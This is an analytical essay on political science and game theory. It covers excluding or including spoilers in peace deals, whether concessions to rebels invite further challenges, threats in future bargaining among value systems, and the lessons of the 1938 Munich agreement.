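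In Cambodia, the UN managed to proceed without the Khmer Rouge, which was responsible for nearly two million deaths when it ruled the country. The group signed a peace agreement in 1991 but then refused to disarm. Its demands included the expulsion of ethnic Vietnamese civilians. The UN refused, allowed the group to rejoin the process later, and redeployed its troops to protect the 1993 election. China and Thailand, which had both backed the Khmer Rouge, supported the vote. The Khmer Rouge launched no major offensive against the election, and in 1997 its own soldiers overthrew its leader, Pol Pot. However, proceeding without the group made the UN dependent on Cambodia's existing government, which was killing its opponents. That government lost the election, used violence to obtain a large share of power anyway, and drove out its coalition partner in 1997.

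### Telling the types apart

RENAMO and UNITA differed in their resources as well as their aims. UNITA had diamond mines and an army that seemed able to win, while RENAMO had no comparable income and only a few thousand troops in reserve. RENAMO's leader, Dhlakama, may have settled for less because he was too weak to hold out for better terms.

The political scientists Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major object to the whole typology of spoilers, arguing that "the kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*). On this view, almost any faction will become greedy if it thinks it can improve its position by force at an acceptable risk, so overseers should watch the balance of power and worry less about leaders' characters.

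Marie-Joëlle Zahar argues in a chapter of Newman and Richmond's *Challenges to peacebuilding* (2006) that parties to a deal weigh the gains from staying in it against the gains from returning to war, and that this calculation changes with their access to money and the resolve of outside powers. She also distinguishes violence from its purpose, since a group may attack to gain a place in the talks. After Lebanon's civil war, the cabinet adopted an electoral law without the Christian opposition, although the peace agreement required support from two-thirds of ministers. The opposition boycotted the 1992 election. Zahar would not have called it a spoiler even if it had fought, because it would have been defending the agreement's terms.

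UNITA's later history fits both accounts. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and his movement signed a ceasefire within six weeks. It has since competed in elections as an opposition party. Stedman can explain this shift because he thinks a group can change type when its leader changes. But UNITA was also close to military defeat by then, which would explain the shift under Greenhill and Major's argument.

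A greedy spoiler is also hard to identify, because its aims by definition shrink when fighting is dangerous. When it is weak, it behaves just like a limited spoiler. Observers can tell the two apart only after the balance of power has shifted, which may be years after the decision to include or exclude the group.

Stedman himself describes how badly experts at the time judged the parties' intentions. Until late summer 1992, American and UN officials worried more about Angola's government than about UNITA. Analysts of Rwanda disagreed about whether Habyarimana was an extremist or a frightened moderate, and experienced observers of Mozambique doubted that RENAMO's aims were limited. Stedman classified the parties using evidence of their intentions at the time, but he already knew how each case had ended. He had only five cases, all from the 1990s with the UN as the main overseer, and he called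 his findings provisional.

The coalition may not need to know the Covenant's type for certain. Excluding the strong Covenant described earlier, with its 30 per cent chance of winning, means a war worth 0.60 to the coalition after its losses of 0.10. If a limited Covenant receives three provinces, it keeps the peace and the coalition has 0.75. A total Covenant takes the provinces and attacks anyway. If the extra land raises its chance of winning to 50 per cent, the coalition is left with 0.40. With *q* as the probability that the Covenant is total, the offer is better than exclusion when

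0.75(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* > 0.60,

which holds if *q* is below about 0.43. Suppose instead that the coalition hands over the provinces in stages, and the Covenant attacks when its chance of winning has risen only to 35 per cent. The offer is then worth making unless *q* exceeds 0.75. Ajello's fund worked roughly like this, because he could stop paying before RENAMO had received very much.

### When the others sign anyway

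Many mediators have feared that a group left out of an agreement would wreck the peace among those who signed. In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) tested this on 82 agreements in 40 internal conflicts, with data through the end of 2004. She counted peace as broken when fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year. Her models adjusted for factors such as war intensity and the presence of peacekeepers.

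| Comparison | Difference in the risk of renewed fighting | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories, when a deal leaves some group out instead of including all | 25% lower | No |
| All parties together, when a deal leaves some group out instead of including all | 84% higher | Yes |
| Rebel groups that did not sign, compared with those that did | 100% higher | Yes |
| Signatories, when a group outside the deal is fighting instead of at peace | 5% higher | No |

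Nilsson's explanation is that the parties know who is missing when they sign, and would not sign if they expected the absent group's attacks to ruin the deal. In the Philippines, the government and the Moro National Liberation Front kept the peace they made in 1996 while two other groups went on fighting. In Colombia, the government's 1991 agreement with the rebel group EPL held for 13 years, by her measure, despite continued war with the much larger FARC.

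Her evidence that outside violence does not harm peace between the signatories is weaker than it sounds. That peace broke down only 33 times in the analysis behind the last row. The published figures imply a 95 per cent range for the effect of outside violence, from less than half the risk of breakdown to more than two and a half times the risk. Some excluded groups may well have destabilised the agreements that left them out without this showing up in the average.

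The higher risk among groups that did not sign is also hard to interpret, because Nilsson counts a group as excluded whether the others turned it away or it rejected their terms. Groups that refuse to sign are presumably the most eager to keep fighting, so offering every excluded group a share would not necessarily have halved their risk. Her sample also omits wars without any agreement, so, as she acknowledges, it cannot be used to determine whether a partial deal is better than none, which is often the choice negotiators face.

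### The price of including everyone

An agreement that needs more signatures is harder to reach. If each of two groups has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a deal, both will accept 64 per cent of the time. With five groups, all will accept 33 per cent of the time. The groups may also bargain harder, because the last to sign can demand a large part of what everyone else would gain from peace. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, found that civil wars last longer when more parties have the power to block a settlement. This may be partly because long wars give factions more time to split.

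An armed group left out of a peace agreement keeps its power to continue the war. The Colombian government made peace with the EPL in 1991, but the wider war could not end while FARC was still fighting. A partial agreement is most useful when the excluded group is too weak to keep a major war going, or when peace with the others frees enough troops to contain it.

Signing may also matter less than what happens afterwards. In *Why Peace Fails*, Call (2012) examined 15 cases in which civil war returned and concluded that political exclusion mattered more than poverty, natural resources or weak states. He focused largely on governments that shut out their former opponents after a war. A group can sign an agreement and later be shut out this way, and Nilsson would still count it as a signatory. Marshall and Ishiyama (2016) similarly found in *Does Political Inclusion of Rebel Parties Promote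 Peace after Civil Conflict?* that settlements failed less often when the main rebel parties took part in national government. However, governments may be more willing to admit former rebels who already seem peaceful.

The kind of power-sharing offered to signatories can also affect the groups left out. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, describes research which found that territorial power-sharing and proportional armies produce a more durable peace than pacts among elites. *Peace for our time*, a study of agreements signed in Africa and Asia between 1989 and 2006, found that personalised power-sharing, which benefits particular leaders, was associated with fewer battle deaths in fighting outside the agreement, while structural arrangements made new rebellions easier. Reforms that reassure the signatories may therefore do little to calm the groups outside, although the two studies measured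 different outcomes.

In a more recent case, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it is harder to separate insiders from outsiders. Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025. The rebel group M23, which had captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu that year, was not a party to it and negotiated separately with Congo in Qatar. In December, days after the two presidents met in Washington to reaffirm the agreement, M23 entered another city, Uvira. UN investigators have reported that Rwanda supports M23, which Rwanda denies. If the investigators are right, a signatory was helping a group outside the agreement to fight, which cannot be seen from a count of signatories.

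### The Taliban and the Bonn talks

In November 2001, as the Taliban's government in Afghanistan collapsed under American bombing, the UN brought four Afghan groups together near Bonn to choose an interim administration. It did not invite the Taliban. The Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main enemy in the civil war, received the defence, interior and foreign ministries, and Hamid Karzai became the interim leader. The Taliban rebuilt itself as an insurgency and retook Kabul in August 2021.

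Some evidence suggests the Taliban would have settled for very little. As the Bonn talks ended, Taliban leaders in Kandahar were discussing surrender with Karzai, reportedly in return for safety. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, publicly rejected any deal that would let the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, live there in dignity. *No Good Men Among the Living*, by the journalist Anand Gopal (2014), describes Taliban members who went home and tried to live quietly. American forces and their Afghan allies raided and arrested many who had stopped fighting, often on tips from people with private grudges. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who led the Bonn talks, later said it had been a mistake not to approach the Taliban in the following two years.

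There are good reasons to doubt that a lasting settlement was available. The Taliban had refused to hand over Osama bin Laden even when refusing meant war with the United States. Omar went into hiding instead of surrendering, so nobody knows whether he would have honoured what his colleagues discussed. The Northern Alliance might have walked out if the Taliban had come to Bonn. The Taliban was also at its weakest, with a refuge across the border in Pakistan. Terms that seemed generous in December 2001 might have seemed poor once it had recovered a few years later, so a promise to keep them would have been hard to believe.

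The Taliban's later conduct supports both sides. The movement, which American officials had refused to deal with, negotiated and signed an agreement with the United States in February 2020. That agreement excluded the Afghan government, the successor to the administration formed at Bonn. When the Taliban then had the chance to take the whole country, it did so rather than share power.

A place in government in 2001 would therefore probably not have satisfied the Taliban for long, even if the Northern Alliance had tolerated it. The evidence for a missed opportunity is stronger for ordinary Taliban members and local commanders. Karzai and the Americans could have offered them safety at home even with no Taliban delegates at the Bonn conference. The Taliban's leaders might still have started an insurgency from Pakistan, but they would have had fewer grievances to exploit when recruiting.

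## Whether concessions encourage other challengers

Other groups watch when a government makes concessions to rebels. If the coalition gives the Covenant three provinces to end a revolt, groups that had been paying their taxes quietly, such as the fishing ports and the hill clans, may conclude that revolts win concessions. The argument for inclusion assumes that giving a group a share will not lead to worse demands later. That assumption could fail even if the Covenant keeps its word and, unlike Hitler after Munich, never demands more, because other groups could make demands of their own.

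### The chain store and its rivals

Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game models the worry that conceding to one challenger will encourage others. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a rival shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by investing elsewhere. If the competitor enters and the chain shares the market peacefully, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war, both earn 0.

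Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines a chain that fights the first seven entrants and so deters the next nine. It earns nothing in the first seven towns and 9 × 5 = 45 in the next nine, which is already more than the 40 it would earn by sharing every market. Similarly, a government might fight several expensive wars over worthless territory and still gain overall.

But the plan fails if everyone reasons backward from the last town. There, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor, who knows this, enters. A price war in the 19th town cannot change what happens in the 20th, so the chain shares the market in the 19th too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so if everyone is rational and knows all the payoffs, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he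 still found deterrence the more plausible outcome.

In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that deterrence works again if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers price wars. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if the chance of a price war is above one half. Only a tough chain would fight in the last town, so the last competitor stays out only if the chance of toughness exceeds one half. The competitor before that also has to worry about an ordinary chain that fights to look tough. In equilibrium this bluffing doubles the chance of a price war, so a one-in-four chance of toughness is enough to keep that competitor out. Each earlier town halves the required chance again. With ten towns to go it is 1 in 1,024, so a chain with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being tough keeps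 out the first 11 competitors without a fight.

A hard line is therefore most worthwhile when many challengers are waiting and none of them knows how much the government minds fighting. It also depends on the challengers having something to lose. Selten's competitors earn 1 by staying out and 0 in a price war. If a price war left them with 1.5, they would enter whatever the chain's reputation. Similarly, the strong Covenant has a 30 per cent chance of winning, which makes war worth 0.20 to it, while submission is worth nothing, so refusing it a share cannot deter it. A refusal can deter only the ports and the clans, if they prefer submission to war, and the coalition has to fight the Covenant to deter them.

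In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had Princeton students play a version of the game for money. An ordinary defender got 300 points if nobody challenged, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. A third of the defenders instead had payoffs that made fighting worthwhile in itself. Students who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge that defender. The number of challengers mattered much less than the theory predicts, since defenders facing four of them fought about as readily as defenders facing eight. Many ordinary defenders also gave in to the very first challenger, even after several rounds of practice. The experiment supports the basic fear that concessions encourage more challenges, but students who declined to challenge got a guaranteed 95 points, and the coalition's constitution offers the Covenant much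 less than that.

### Governments facing separatists

Walter applied the chain-store argument to countries with several ethnic groups. *Building Reputation* (2006) used data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, and its main analysis covered 86 movements from 51 countries. Governments were less likely to make concessions where the country had more ethnic groups and where the land that others might later claim was more valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. A companion study, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), covered 1940 to 2000 and found that ethnic groups were more likely to seek self-determination if the government had already given in to another group. On this view, which Walter develops in *Reputation and Civil War*, Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh mainly to deter its other minorities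 from trying to secede.

The first of these findings has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, built a new list of 464 self-determination movements and compared 51 cases that appeared in both data sets. Walter had recorded no concession in 59 per cent of these cases. Sambanis and colleagues put the figure at 4 per cent if minor concessions count, or 16 per cent on a stricter definition. Walter's data recorded no concessions by India to the Nagas and the Tripuris, although both got their own states, and none to Eritrea, although it won independence. With the corrected records, governments of diverse countries were no more likely to refuse concessions than other governments. The original result also disappeared when India was excluded.

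The finding by Sambanis and colleagues is a serious problem for the claim that governments hold out to protect their reputations. It is weaker evidence on whether they would be right to do so, because the study covered how governments treat challengers, not how other groups react. Walter found that refusal discourages later challenges, but governments may refuse most often when they are strong, and strong governments would face fewer challenges anyway.

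Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, examined territorial concessions around the world from 1989 to 2004 and found no evidence that they set off new separatist conflicts, either in the same country or across borders.

Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, offer the best explanation so far of why the studies disagree. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013, and separated concessions made after fighting from concessions to groups that had not fought. Only concessions made after fighting were associated with new separatist wars, and only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a place in government. For such a group, seeing a former rebel group win autonomy raised the risk of rebellion by a little over 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect faded almost to nothing within ten years. Seeing former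 rebels join the government added almost two points for excluded groups, while groups that already had a share of power did not react.

The effect of autonomy came mostly from the years before 1990, which helps to explain why Forsberg, who studied later years, did not find it. The contrast between violent and peaceful challengers is less certain than the main result, because the estimates for peaceful challengers are imprecise and the difference is only marginally significant.

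The way the earlier war ended also seems to matter. New revolts were less likely after a rebel victory, and much more likely when a government beat the rebels but still gave them autonomy. This makes sense if other groups are judging what they would gain from a revolt themselves. A weak group can learn little about its own prospects from the victory of an unusually strong rebel army, but when even defeated rebels get autonomy, it may conclude that almost any group could gain by revolting.

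These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much imitation reduces the gain from a concession. If the first-year effect is 2.5 points and fades at the rate that Bormann and Savun assume, it adds up to about 6 points per group over a decade. The average country in their data had four excluded groups, so every four concessions to rebels would lead to about one extra war. For the coalition, settling with a limited Covenant was worth 0.75 and fighting it 0.60, a gain of 0.15. If an extra war also means a loss of 0.15, imitation would reduce that gain by only about 0.04. With 20 excluded groups, the reduction would be 0.18, more than the whole gain, and the coalition should refuse to settle. This probably exaggerates the danger, since each group was less likely to rebel in countries with many groups.

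Refusing concessions can also spread conflict. In the same data, each war the government was already fighting elsewhere roughly doubled the odds that another group would start one. A government that keeps fighting to deter other groups may therefore provoke some of them to rebel.

One remedy is to make concessions before anyone fights, including to the groups that are watching. India did something like this in the 1950s, when Jawaharlal Nehru's government redrew states along linguistic lines but dealt only with leaders who rejected violence. More movements then asked for their own states, but they did not organise armed revolts. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread through the north-east.

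However, even peaceful concessions may produce more claimants. *Separatist Wars Partition and World Order* argues that people create nations, partly in response to what the major powers reward, and that partitioning countries case by case would make all states less secure. If so, a study that starts from a list of existing groups could miss some of the harm that concessions cause.

### Terrorists and kidnappers

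Ethnic rebels usually want something they could hold by force, such as a valley or a town. Terrorists who attack civilians rely much more on others giving in, so their record is a harder test of whether violence works.

By one measure, terrorism rarely achieves its policy aims. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), by the political scientist Max Abrahms, examines 28 groups that the US government listed as foreign terrorist organisations. Together they had 42 policy aims and achieved three, or 7 per cent. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers achieved none. Abrahms suggests that people under attack conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, and so see no point in meeting its stated demands.

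In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas reached a less comforting result using monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010. Rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get into negotiations and received more concessions. Both findings can be true, because a seat at the talks is far less than most rebels are fighting for. But a small group that the government has ignored for years might consider one worth a bombing campaign, and Thomas's results are more relevant to such a group than Abrahms's list of failures.

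Kidnapping for ransom is the clearest case of harming people to extract payment. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in 2016 that terrorists' successes in hostage negotiations led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries examined.

Refusing to pay ransoms does not necessarily protect a government's own citizens. A 2017 report from the think tank New America, which covered 1,185 Western hostages, found no clear evidence that the American and British refusals had made kidnappers avoid Americans and Britons. Jihadist groups had freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments were widely believed to pay, and 25 per cent of their American hostages. Kidnappers often take whichever foreigner they can reach, so ransoms from one country help fund kidnappings of other countries' citizens. A country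 that refuses alone bears most of the harm from refusing but gets only part of the benefit. If the Merchants will pay off any gang that burns barns, the Farmers gain little by refusing to pay.

### Who would fight without being paid

The gang burns barns in order to be paid to stop, so a reputation for never paying would lead it to find other work. The Covenant wants land and would fight for it even if nobody could ever pay it to stop. Paying the Covenant therefore settles a conflict that already exists, while paying the gang creates conflicts that otherwise wouldn't.

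A party's demand can combine a legitimate claim with extortion. Suppose war is worth 0.20 to the Covenant, but it demands 0.30 and says that it will otherwise fight and also burn the harvest, which would gain it nothing. The first 0.20 reflects what it could expect to win by fighting. The other 0.10 rests only on the threat to burn the harvest, and the coalition could refuse that part while still offering enough to make peace attractive.

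There is little doubt that the Bodos, an indigenous people of Assam in north-eastern India, wanted a state of their own. But in 1989 one of their rebel leaders explained the choice of violence by saying that the Indian government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force". According to Bormann and Savun, he pointed to the accords it had signed with the Mizo, Tripuri and Gorkha movements. The Bodos got an autonomous council in 1993, and further accords followed in 2003 and 2020, after more violence.

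If Delhi could never have conceded anything, the Bodos would still have had their grievance, and some might have tried to drive other communities off the land. But they would have had much less reason to attack the state, since blowing up bridges could bring them self-government only if Delhi conceded it. The Bodos resisted because they were excluded, but Delhi's record of concessions explains a good part of why they chose to attack the state. The same is true of many guerrilla wars, because rebels who can't take the capital can win only by making the government tired of fighting. A strict rule against rewarding harm would rule out most peace agreements with separatists.

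The two sides would also disagree about who is threatening whom. Delhi starts from the existing map, so it sees a bombing as harm the rebels have added and autonomy as the ransom. A Bodo nationalist might start from the time before settlers arrived in large numbers. He would then see the state as using soldiers to keep something it took, and autonomy as giving part of it back. They could agree on what each side did and still disagree about this, because they dispute what each was entitled to without a deal.

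Forethought suggests recognising a threat by whether its target would consider the world better if the other party had never been involved. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays, Bob will probably think so whether or not he pays. But this test also catches honest competitors. The Farmers would have more land if the Covenant had never existed, but that does not make the Covenant a gang. A better test is what the party would do if it could not be paid, although nobody can observe this and a gang has reason to invent a grievance. The best available evidence is probably what the party did before anyone offered to pay, and whether it gains anything directly from the violence.

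### Threats among value systems

The same problem could arise on a much larger scale if groups with different values divide up the resources of space. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the Forethought essay, think that bargaining among such groups is the most likely route to a very good future, but that threats like Alice's, to create what others most hate, could ruin it.

Such a threat need not be a bluff. In a summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill notes that some groups could bind themselves to carry out a threat, or could modify themselves. Alice, for example, might make herself really want animals to suffer. She would then hurt them even if nobody could pay her to stop, and so would pass the test that separates the Covenant from the gang, which means Bob would also have to ask why she came to want this.

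Binding commitments also make it more likely that somebody carries out a threat. If Alice has committed to punish refusal and Bob has committed never to concede, and neither learned of the other's commitment in time, the animals suffer and nobody gains.

A few such accidents could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose that a unit of resources spent on the worst things does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent on the best things does good. If executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 of what it could have been. At 2 per cent, it is slightly worse than nothing. Some moral views limit how much value good things can add and count bad things separately. On these views, a civilisation that has already reached the limit cannot make up for the harm by creating more good.

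Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. We can only guess how likely any of this is. They say they have not looked into the matter deeply, and that researchers publish little about it because spreading the ideas could make threats more common.

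The simplest defence is the chain store's, which is to refuse to concede and to make that policy known in advance. It works better when others can verify the policy than when they have to infer it from past fights, but it fails against anyone who has already made a binding commitment. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposes giving an agent an additional, harmless goal that threateners would target instead of what it really cares about. This is hard to arrange because threateners must find the substitute just as good a target. The parties could also outlaw threats and punish anyone who makes one. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all sides would accept such a law or that it would last, although they think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

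A law of this kind would need the consent of the groups most tempted to break it. The Farmers and the Merchants, with six provinces each, would have a lot to lose if threats were common, so they would have good reason to sign. The Covenant has nothing that anyone could extort from it, so by signing it would only give up its one means of getting a share.

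## Appeasement and what Munich shows

Even if no other group copies the Covenant, the Covenant itself may later ask for more. The usual cautionary example is the Munich agreement, which Germany, Britain, France and Italy signed in September 1938. Adolf Hitler had threatened war over the Sudetenland, the borderlands of Czechoslovakia where most of its three million Germans lived, and the agreement gave him the territory. He had called it his last territorial demand in Europe. Less than six months after the agreement, his troops marched into Prague, and in September 1939 they invaded Poland.

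Appeasement means making concessions to satisfy a rival's demands and avoid war. Jeffrey Record writes in a study for the US Army War College that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than the appeasement of Nazi Germany. People who cite Munich usually claim that conceding reveals weakness, that it makes the rival stronger, and that Hitler could never have been satisfied. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A rival may gain a fortress without thinking any less of its opponent's resolve, and a rival with modest aims may get what it wants and stop.

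### Concessions that make the rival stronger

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the land each holds today determines its chance of winning a war tomorrow. In the model, if a small loss of land always means a small loss of strength, the state under pressure concedes rather than fights, even though each concession leaves it weaker when it faces the next demand. Its rival can demand so little land in each round that fighting over it is not worthwhile. The states never go to war, although one may eventually lose all its territory.

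In the simplest version, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and one state makes all the demands. Each year, that state can take a share of the land equal to *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is the damage a war would do to the other state and δ is the value the other state puts on next year's benefits relative to this year's. If the damage equals twice the yearly value of all the land and δ is 0.9, the other state gives up 2 per cent of the land a year. Starting from an even split, it has no land left after about 25 years. If δ is 0.95, it gives up only 0.5 per cent a year and lasts about a century.

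Whether the concessions stop depends on how much strength the land brings. Suppose the Covenant holds a quarter of the country, an even split would give each side an even chance of winning a war, and every extra 10 per cent of the land adds 5 points to a side's chance. The Covenant then has a 37.5 per cent chance of winning. If each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the country by fighting, war is worth 32.5 per cent to the Covenant. That is more than the 25 per cent it holds, so it demands more. Once it has 40 per cent, fighting is worth no more than what it already has. The coalition would rather fight than let the Covenant keep more than 60 per cent. In Fearon's model, the concessions end with the Covenant holding between 40 and 60 per cent.

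The outcome is very different if every extra 10 per cent of the land adds 20 percentage points to the share a side can expect from fighting. A side with 60 per cent of the land could expect 65 per cent from fighting, and one with 70 per cent could expect 85. Each gain widens the gap between what the larger side has and what it could take, so its demands grow until the smaller side has almost nothing left.

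A small concession can also bring a sudden jump in power. Fearon gives rivers, mountains and fixed border fortifications as likely causes. A state that surrenders its fortified line will have to face the next demand without it, so it may fight over land that it would willingly give to a rival it could trust to stop there. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough and the rival is dissatisfied. Powell traces this result to the assumption that war causes a one-time loss, which matters little to very patient states. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction of the benefits, the jump can cause war only if it reaches the same threshold as for preventive war, which is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the benefits.

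Powell's example of territory that affects later bargaining is Czechoslovakia, whose main border defences stood in the Sudetenland. Suppose that Germany had a 50 per cent chance of beating Czechoslovakia and its allies while the Czechs held those defences, and an 80 per cent chance afterwards. That 30-point increase should have led the defenders to fight. But Britain and France, whose support could have made resistance worthwhile, agreed at Munich to give up the Czech defences. Czechoslovakia had no seat there, and the two governments made it clear that it would fight alone if it refused the terms. Alone, it had little hope even with its fortifications, so surrendering them lowered its chances much less than the alliance's.

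### Finding out what the rival wants

The British government did not know in 1938 how much Hitler wanted. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, describes the choice facing a declining state that is unsure of a rising rival's aims. The declining state prefers concessions to war if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it prefers to fight as soon as possible, because it is getting weaker. Conceding a little at a time helps it learn which kind of rival it faces, but its position weakens while it learns.

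Suppose the coalition thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Covenant wants the whole country. That is below the cut-off of about 43 per cent calculated earlier, so the coalition offers three provinces. A Covenant with limited aims would make a new demand one time in five, and a Covenant that wanted everything always would. After a new demand, the chance that the Covenant wants everything rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68 per cent. The coalition now has good reason to refuse, but that doesn't make its first offer a mistake.

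Powell reads British policy in much this way. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official in the Foreign Office, accepted that Austria and the Sudetenland might be only the first step in an eastward expansion, but warned against jumping to that conclusion. Many in Britain also thought Germany had a fair grievance about the peace terms of 1919. The occupation of Prague was much harder to excuse, because most people there were Czech and Hitler could no longer claim he only wanted to unite Germans. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that if Hitler was set on taking territory in eastern Europe, Britain could not satisfy him.

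So war became more likely as the British learned more. This is hard to explain with the standard bargaining model, in which a state that knows its rival's terms always prefers meeting them to fighting. A commitment problem would explain the British choice. A Germany that controlled eastern Europe could have demanded far more from the West, and no promise from Hitler could have ruled that out. There may therefore be no safe way to satisfy a rival, even when its current demand is modest.

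Powell considers another explanation, that Hitler misjudged Britain. After the British gave way over Czechoslovakia, Hitler may have expected them to give way over Poland. This fits the events of 1939 quite well, but it is a poor explanation for Germany's all-out offensive in 1940, when Hitler had much less reason to doubt that Britain would fight.

Hitler's statements suggest that no offer would have been enough. As an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts, he told his senior generals and his foreign minister in November 1937 that Germany had to fight a war for living space by 1943. Two weeks later Halifax assured him that Britain would not oppose changes in Austria, Czechoslovakia and Danzig if they came about without force. Record concludes that appeasement failed because Hitler could not be appeased, and that he could not be deterred either. If so, a firm stand in 1938 would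 have started the war a year earlier instead of preventing it, and the debate about Munich is over when it was better to fight.

### Whether Britain gained by waiting

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany mainly to buy time. They distinguish three aims of appeasement: resolving a rival's grievances, placating a lesser enemy to concentrate on a greater one, and delaying a war until the conceding side has rearmed or found allies. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected that they would probably have to fight. The leaders believed that the balance of power had already turned in Germany's favour by 1936, and that British rearmament would turn it back by the end of the decade. This interpretation is in line with a broader change among historians, who revised the traditional view of appeasement after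 Britain opened its archives in the late 1960s, as *New Perspectives on Appeasement* describes.

According to the review *On Appeasement*, Tim Bouverie's history of the period treats the "buying time" defence of Chamberlain as a justification invented afterwards. In Bouverie's view, Chamberlain saw appeasement as a permanent solution and was reluctant to speed up rearmament even after Munich. The reviewer is sympathetic but complains that Bouverie gives the question only a few paragraphs. Chamberlain's record does not fit either account neatly. As finance minister in 1934, he asked for plans that treated Germany as a possible major threat within five years, which suggests he was aware of the danger.

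Even a deliberate delay can be a bad bargain. The historian Williamson Murray, in an article published by the International Churchill Society (2015), describes how weak Germany was in 1938. Barely half of the German air force's aircraft were ready for operations, many of its pilots were poorly trained, and it had almost no reserves. One officer of the air fleet facing Britain thought it could inflict only pinpricks. In October, the Reich Defence Committee, which coordinated German war preparations, reported severe strain on the economy. General Alfred Jodl's diary, quoted in a Nuremberg trial transcript on the history website PHDN, records that a few generals tried to warn Hitler in August 1938 about defects in the army's preparations.

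Britain used the extra year to build modern fighters and extend its radar network, and both proved vital in 1940. Meanwhile, Germany gained Czechoslovakia's tanks, guns and arms factories, and no longer had to face its army. Waiting makes sense only if it improves one's own position by more than the rival's. If a year of rearmament raised Britain's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but giving up the Sudetenland lowered it by 20, Britain was worse off for waiting. Murray finds that the balance shifted heavily towards Germany. The military evidence seems to favour this view, though nobody can know how a war in 1938 would have gone.

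Playing for time also gives a rival that can see its opponent rearming a reason to attack before the work is finished. Alexandroff and Rosecrance point out in *Deterrence in 1939* that Britain did try to deter Germany after the occupation of Prague, but could threaten only defeat in a long war. Germany's prospects in a short war looked excellent, especially after its pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939.

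### What rivals learn when a country backs down

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by the Allies' record of keeping commitments. They took the threats seriously when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. This finding contradicts the seemingly obvious view that Munich taught Hitler to despise British threats. Press had earlier found the same pattern in American and British archives on the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, as he reports in his thesis, *What causes credibility?* Western leaders worried constantly about their own reputations, yet they found Soviet threats more credible as Soviet power grew, even though the Soviet Union had repeatedly made threats and backed down.

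According to notes of a speech in August 1939, Hitler told his commanders that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. A single boast to nervous generals is weak evidence of how he made his decisions, but it makes it hard to believe that his memory of Munich played no part.

Statistics on many more disputes suggest the opposite of what Press concluded. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) used data on 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to open fighting. The study counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and adjusted for factors such as relative strength, alliances and how many disputes a country had been in.

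| Comparison | Difference in the risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Country that backed down last year, compared with one that had not done so for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges by the country it backed down to | About 60% higher |
| Country that backed down over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| Country with no military victory in ten years, compared with one that won last year | 50% higher |

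Backing down over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Replacing the leader who had backed down made no detectable difference.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used a rival's past behaviour to judge how much it cares about the issue, so they discuss new information such as troop movements. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister recalled that Britain had negotiated over Suez and Rhodesia instead of using force, and he expected it to do so again. A historian who read only the records of the crisis after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

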